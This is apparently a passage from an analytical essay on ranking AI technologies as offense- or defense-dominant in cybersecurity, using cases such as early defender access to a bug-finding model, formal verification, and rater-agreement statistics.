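| OpenAI | Who has advanced capabilities first | Defenders who get early access | Defenders, for a limited time |

OpenAI and the British agency could both be right. Defenders with early access may gain for a year while most organizations, which have older systems and fewer experts, fall further behind attackers. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an example from February 2026, when a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. The same attacker would have achieved much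 less against a company with ordinary precautions.

Whole countries can be in the weaker position. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) considers a country whose enemies attack with the most capable models while its own defenders cannot get equivalent ones because of price, poor infrastructure or another state's export decision. An assessment based on defenders in the United States would mislead the weaker country's government.

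### What happened when defenders got a model first

In April 2026 Anthropic, another AI developer, began Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute had tested the model on a simulated attack against a corporate network. The model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders. A test like this measures how well a model attacks but not the balance between offense and defense, because nobody is using the model to defend.

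Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared what happened next at the firms that had access and at Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms excluded. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the excluded firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent.

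The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell by about two-thirds because firms disclosed more flaws, while the number exploited did not change. Suppose firms disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them. If firms then disclose 2,500 and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls from 1.4 to 0.56 percent even though no attacks have been prevented. Mosk thinks the model let defenders find flaws that attackers had not yet discovered, which fits the figures. The figures are good evidence that publishing so many flaws did not quickly lead to more attacks, but weaker evidence that attacks became rarer.

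The program also shows the effect of a head start, since attackers did not have the same model. By Fearon's test, this is like Prussia's early use of railways and cannot show which side would gain if both had the technology. Mosk could see when a firm published a fix but not whether its customers installed it.

Some benefits reached companies without access to the model. Independent researchers, whom companies pay for reporting flaws, had no access either. Those who had worked only on software from the firms with access reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other firms' software. A forecast limited to the firms with access would have missed this benefit.

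### Proving software safe and breaking codes

The ability of recent AI systems to reason carefully about mathematics and code can be classified as offensive or defensive, depending on the task. AI developers reported a defensive use of this ability and an apparently offensive one within seven weeks of each other.

The first was formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as it should. Unlike a test, which checks particular inputs, a proof covers every input within stated limits. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its Claude models, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 widely available software libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

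A rater would probably call this defensive, since a proof that no input can crash a program does not help anyone crash it. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 test programs, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one kind of computer. An attacker could still use a stolen password or a part of the software that the proofs do not cover. Until users install the repairs, knowing about the old bugs helps an attacker as much as it helps the people fixing them.

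On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company had discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods now used online. These methods rely on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard for an attacker to solve, and the weaknesses lie in those problems. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

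Finding a weakness in a cipher is the first step in breaking it, so a rater who classifies technologies by the task they perform would call this capability offensive. Anthropic and OpenAI present it as defensive because early discovery "gives defenders time to act." Both companies are moving their systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They also point out that other laboratories could make the same discoveries.

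Which description fits better depends on who replaces the old cryptography before an attacker learns to exploit it. A company that switches in time gains from the discovery, but one with equipment it cannot update may lose if someone else finds the same weakness. If the weakness turned out to allow decryption, messages an attacker has already recorded would also be at risk, because switching later does not protect those copies. Outsiders can't yet judge how serious this risk is because the companies have not named the algorithms.

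The two uses also affect each other. A proof can show that a program implements an encryption method exactly as designed, but the program is still insecure if the method is weak. Someone who ranked formal verification highly in November 2026, assuming the underlying cryptography was sound, would have had to reconsider part of the ranking in December.

### One bug-finder, two defenders

How quickly defenders can make repairs can reverse whether a technology is coded as offense- or defense-dominant. In a hypothetical example, an AI bug-finder becomes available to both attackers and defenders. Before it appears, two organizations each have a cost ratio of 2, meaning an attacker must spend twice as much as the defender to succeed. One is a software company that fixes a flaw within days, and the other is a hospital with old machines that it cannot easily update.

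| | Cost ratio before | Cost ratio after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company, patches quickly | 2 | 4 | Favors defense |
| Hospital, cannot patch | 2 | 1 | Favors offense |

The company removes most of the flaws that attackers could have found, so attackers must search longer for rarer ones. The hospital learns about the same flaws but has to leave them in place, and attackers can now find them with little effort. An attacker with 1.5 times the defender's resources would have failed against both organizations before, but now succeeds against the hospital.

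Averaging the two ratios does not help, because the code would depend on which average the rater chose. The ordinary average of 4 and 1 is 2.5, which suggests that the tool favors defense. But the ratio doubled for one organization and halved for the other, and the geometric mean, which treats those changes as equal and opposite, is still 2.

The example also shows why no single ranking of technologies that includes the tool can be correct for both organizations. Suppose a better login system would raise the ratio from 2 to 3 for both. The bug-finder would rank above the login system for the company and below it for the hospital, and more research into the bug-finder itself would not resolve the difference.

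*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises the same issue about organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses. Models in which more investment eventually favors defenders apply only if the defenders invest, because the attacker gains if only the attacker spends more. Knowing whether defenders will invest may be more useful to a government than a rank, because paying to replace the hospital's machines could turn a harmful tool into a helpful one.

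### What agreement between raters can show

A ranking could still be useful if independent raters applying the same rule usually reached the same result. But the percentage of cases they agree on can overstate the ranking's reliability.

Suppose two raters each judge 20 AI technologies, and each calls ten of them defensive.

| | Second rater: defensive | Second rater: not defensive |
|---|---|---|
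| **First rater: defensive** | 6 | 4 |
| **First rater: not defensive** | 4 | 6 |

They agree on 12 of the 20, or 60 percent. If each had picked ten at random, they would still have agreed on about ten, or 50 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, which Levy's survey did not do. Here kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, only a little better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when both raters favor the same answer. If each calls 18 of the 20 technologies defensive but they name different exceptions, they agree on 16, or 80 percent. Because both say "defensive" so often, chance alone would produce 82 percent agreement. Kappa is then about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. The raters share an opinion about AI in general, but their ratings give no evidence that they distinguish between technologies in the same way.

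Twenty cases are also too few to measure agreement precisely. With 12 agreements out of 20 and a kappa of 0.2, the uncertainty range is roughly −0.2 to 0.6, so the true level of agreement could be anything from none to fairly good. An organizer would need many more technologies or more raters to be confident that raters agreed.

The raters would also have to work separately. Like the historians in Levy's survey, writers on AI read one another. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Corsi and colleagues and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* all cite Garfinkel and Dafoe. If raters drawn from this literature agreed that better bug-finding eventually favors defense, they might only be repeating Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

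### Whether anyone can rank in advance

The historical record gives good reasons to doubt rankings made before deployment. Historians knew how the wars of 1525–1650 had ended, and they still disagreed about which side had the advantage. Someone ranking a technology before its release does not know the outcome and also has to predict how people will use it and how their opponents will respond. If a rater had a 70 percent chance of being right about each of the technology's direct effect, its use and the countermeasures, and these chances were independent, the rater would have only a 34 percent chance of being right about all three. Mistakes sometimes cancel out, so the final rating might be right more often than that, but the rater could not know when this had happened.

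The tank shows how hard those predictions are. A forecaster in 1918 could have examined one closely and still not known that Germany would build divisions around it, or that armies would later defend against it with successive belts of anti-tank guns. AI systems also change faster than tanks did. A developer may replace a model within months, and the new version may be better at repairing flaws than at finding them.

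A ranking may also change the outcome it predicts. If a developer restricts a model because raters call it offensive, attackers may never use it, and the raters will seem to have been wrong. A developer that releases a model because raters call it defensive also makes it available to attackers.

Most of Levy's authorities did agree about siege guns after 1450 and mass armies after 1789, and most offense-defense theorists agree that nuclear weapons make conquest harder. In these cases the effect was large, and scholars could say fairly exactly what had become easier or harder. The effects of some AI technologies may be as clear. For example, two raters could disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage online and still agree that proving a program free of a whole class of flaws makes it harder to attack.

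Relative judgments like that require less than classifying a whole era. A historian who calls the nineteenth century defense-dominant is averaging over dozens of states, several inventions and a hundred years. A question such as "Will this bug-finder help criminal gangs more than it helps large hospitals in its first year?" involves one technology, one kind of attacker, one kind of defender and a short period, so everyone will be able to tell if the rater is wrong.

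Researchers can also run experiments with AI that historians could not run with tanks. An organizer can have the same attackers and defenders compete a hundred times with a new model and a hundred times without it. This resembles the yearly contest that Lynn-Jones wanted to hold in the California desert, but would cost much less. Software can record every failed attempt, including the kind that organizers did not count in a cyber exercise Slayton examined. The results would apply less well outside the contest, where hospitals have old machines and attackers choose their victims. Organizers could reduce that gap by including slow and badly equipped defenders.

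The pessimists' argument is therefore strongest against broad rankings, such as one that places "AI for biology" above or below "AI for cybersecurity." These categories contain technologies with opposite effects, and the two fields have no common unit for measuring success. The optimists have the better argument on narrow questions about particular opponents, provided the effect is large compared with the uncertainty. Even an analyst in 1913 who could give only a wide range for the cost ratio could have seen that Germany's plan was a gamble.

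### What a ranking has to state

The past disputes suggest five things a rater should write down before giving a technology any code. The last column applies them to the invented bug-finder.

| What to state | Dispute that arose without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Van Evera and Fearon measured different things and ranked the same centuries in opposite order | Cost of stealing a hospital's patient records, divided by the hospital's spending on security |
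| Opponents | A label for all of Europe hid the difference between Britain and Austria after 1815 | Criminal gangs against hospitals that take months to patch |
| Level | Trenches stopped attacks in battle but helped Germany keep captured land | A year of attacks, instead of a single break-in |
| Horizon | Tanks looked offensive in 1940 and less so in 1943 | The first 12 months after release |
| Assumed use | Biddle found opposite results with similar weapons | Both sides have the tool, and hospitals get no new staff |

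The definition should also state what the technology is compared with. Mosk compared firms that had Mythos with firms that had other AI tools, so the study does not estimate the effect of having AI versus having none. A bug-finding tool might appear to help defenders a lot compared with no tool, but only a little compared with last year's model.

The ranking should show when a reasonable change to one of these assumptions changes the code. For example, raters might estimate how much each of three hypothetical tools would multiply the cost ratio, where a multiplier above 1 means the tool helps defenders.

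| Tool | Estimated effect on the cost ratio | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Program that proves code free of certain flaws | 1.5 to 3 times | Above the email filter |
| Email filter | 1 to 1.2 times | Below the proof program |
| Bug-finder | 0.5 times (cannot patch) to 2 times (patches quickly) | None, unless the ranking names the defender |

The proof program ranks above the filter even at the bottom of its range, so the raters can have some confidence in that order without knowing the exact size of either effect. The bug-finder has no single place in the ranking, but its range is still useful to publish because it shows that a hospital and a software company should expect different results. If the raters make a separate list for each, the bug-finder goes last on the hospital's list. On the company's list it goes above the filter, but the raters still cannot say whether it belongs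 above the proof program.

Raters can sometimes rank two tools even when their ranges overlap. For example, if the effects of both tools depend on how quickly defenders patch, one might multiply the cost ratio by 1 to 3 and the other by 2 to 4, but the second may still be better at every patching speed. Raters should therefore compare the tools under one set of assumptions at a time, and withhold a rank only if the order reverses between sets.

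They should also withhold a rank if trained raters using the same definition agree little more often than they would by chance, or if the technologies have no common measure of success. When they give a rank, they should say what would change it. For the cryptographic weaknesses, that could be evidence that attackers have found them too, or that most hospitals, banks and governments have finished replacing the old algorithms.
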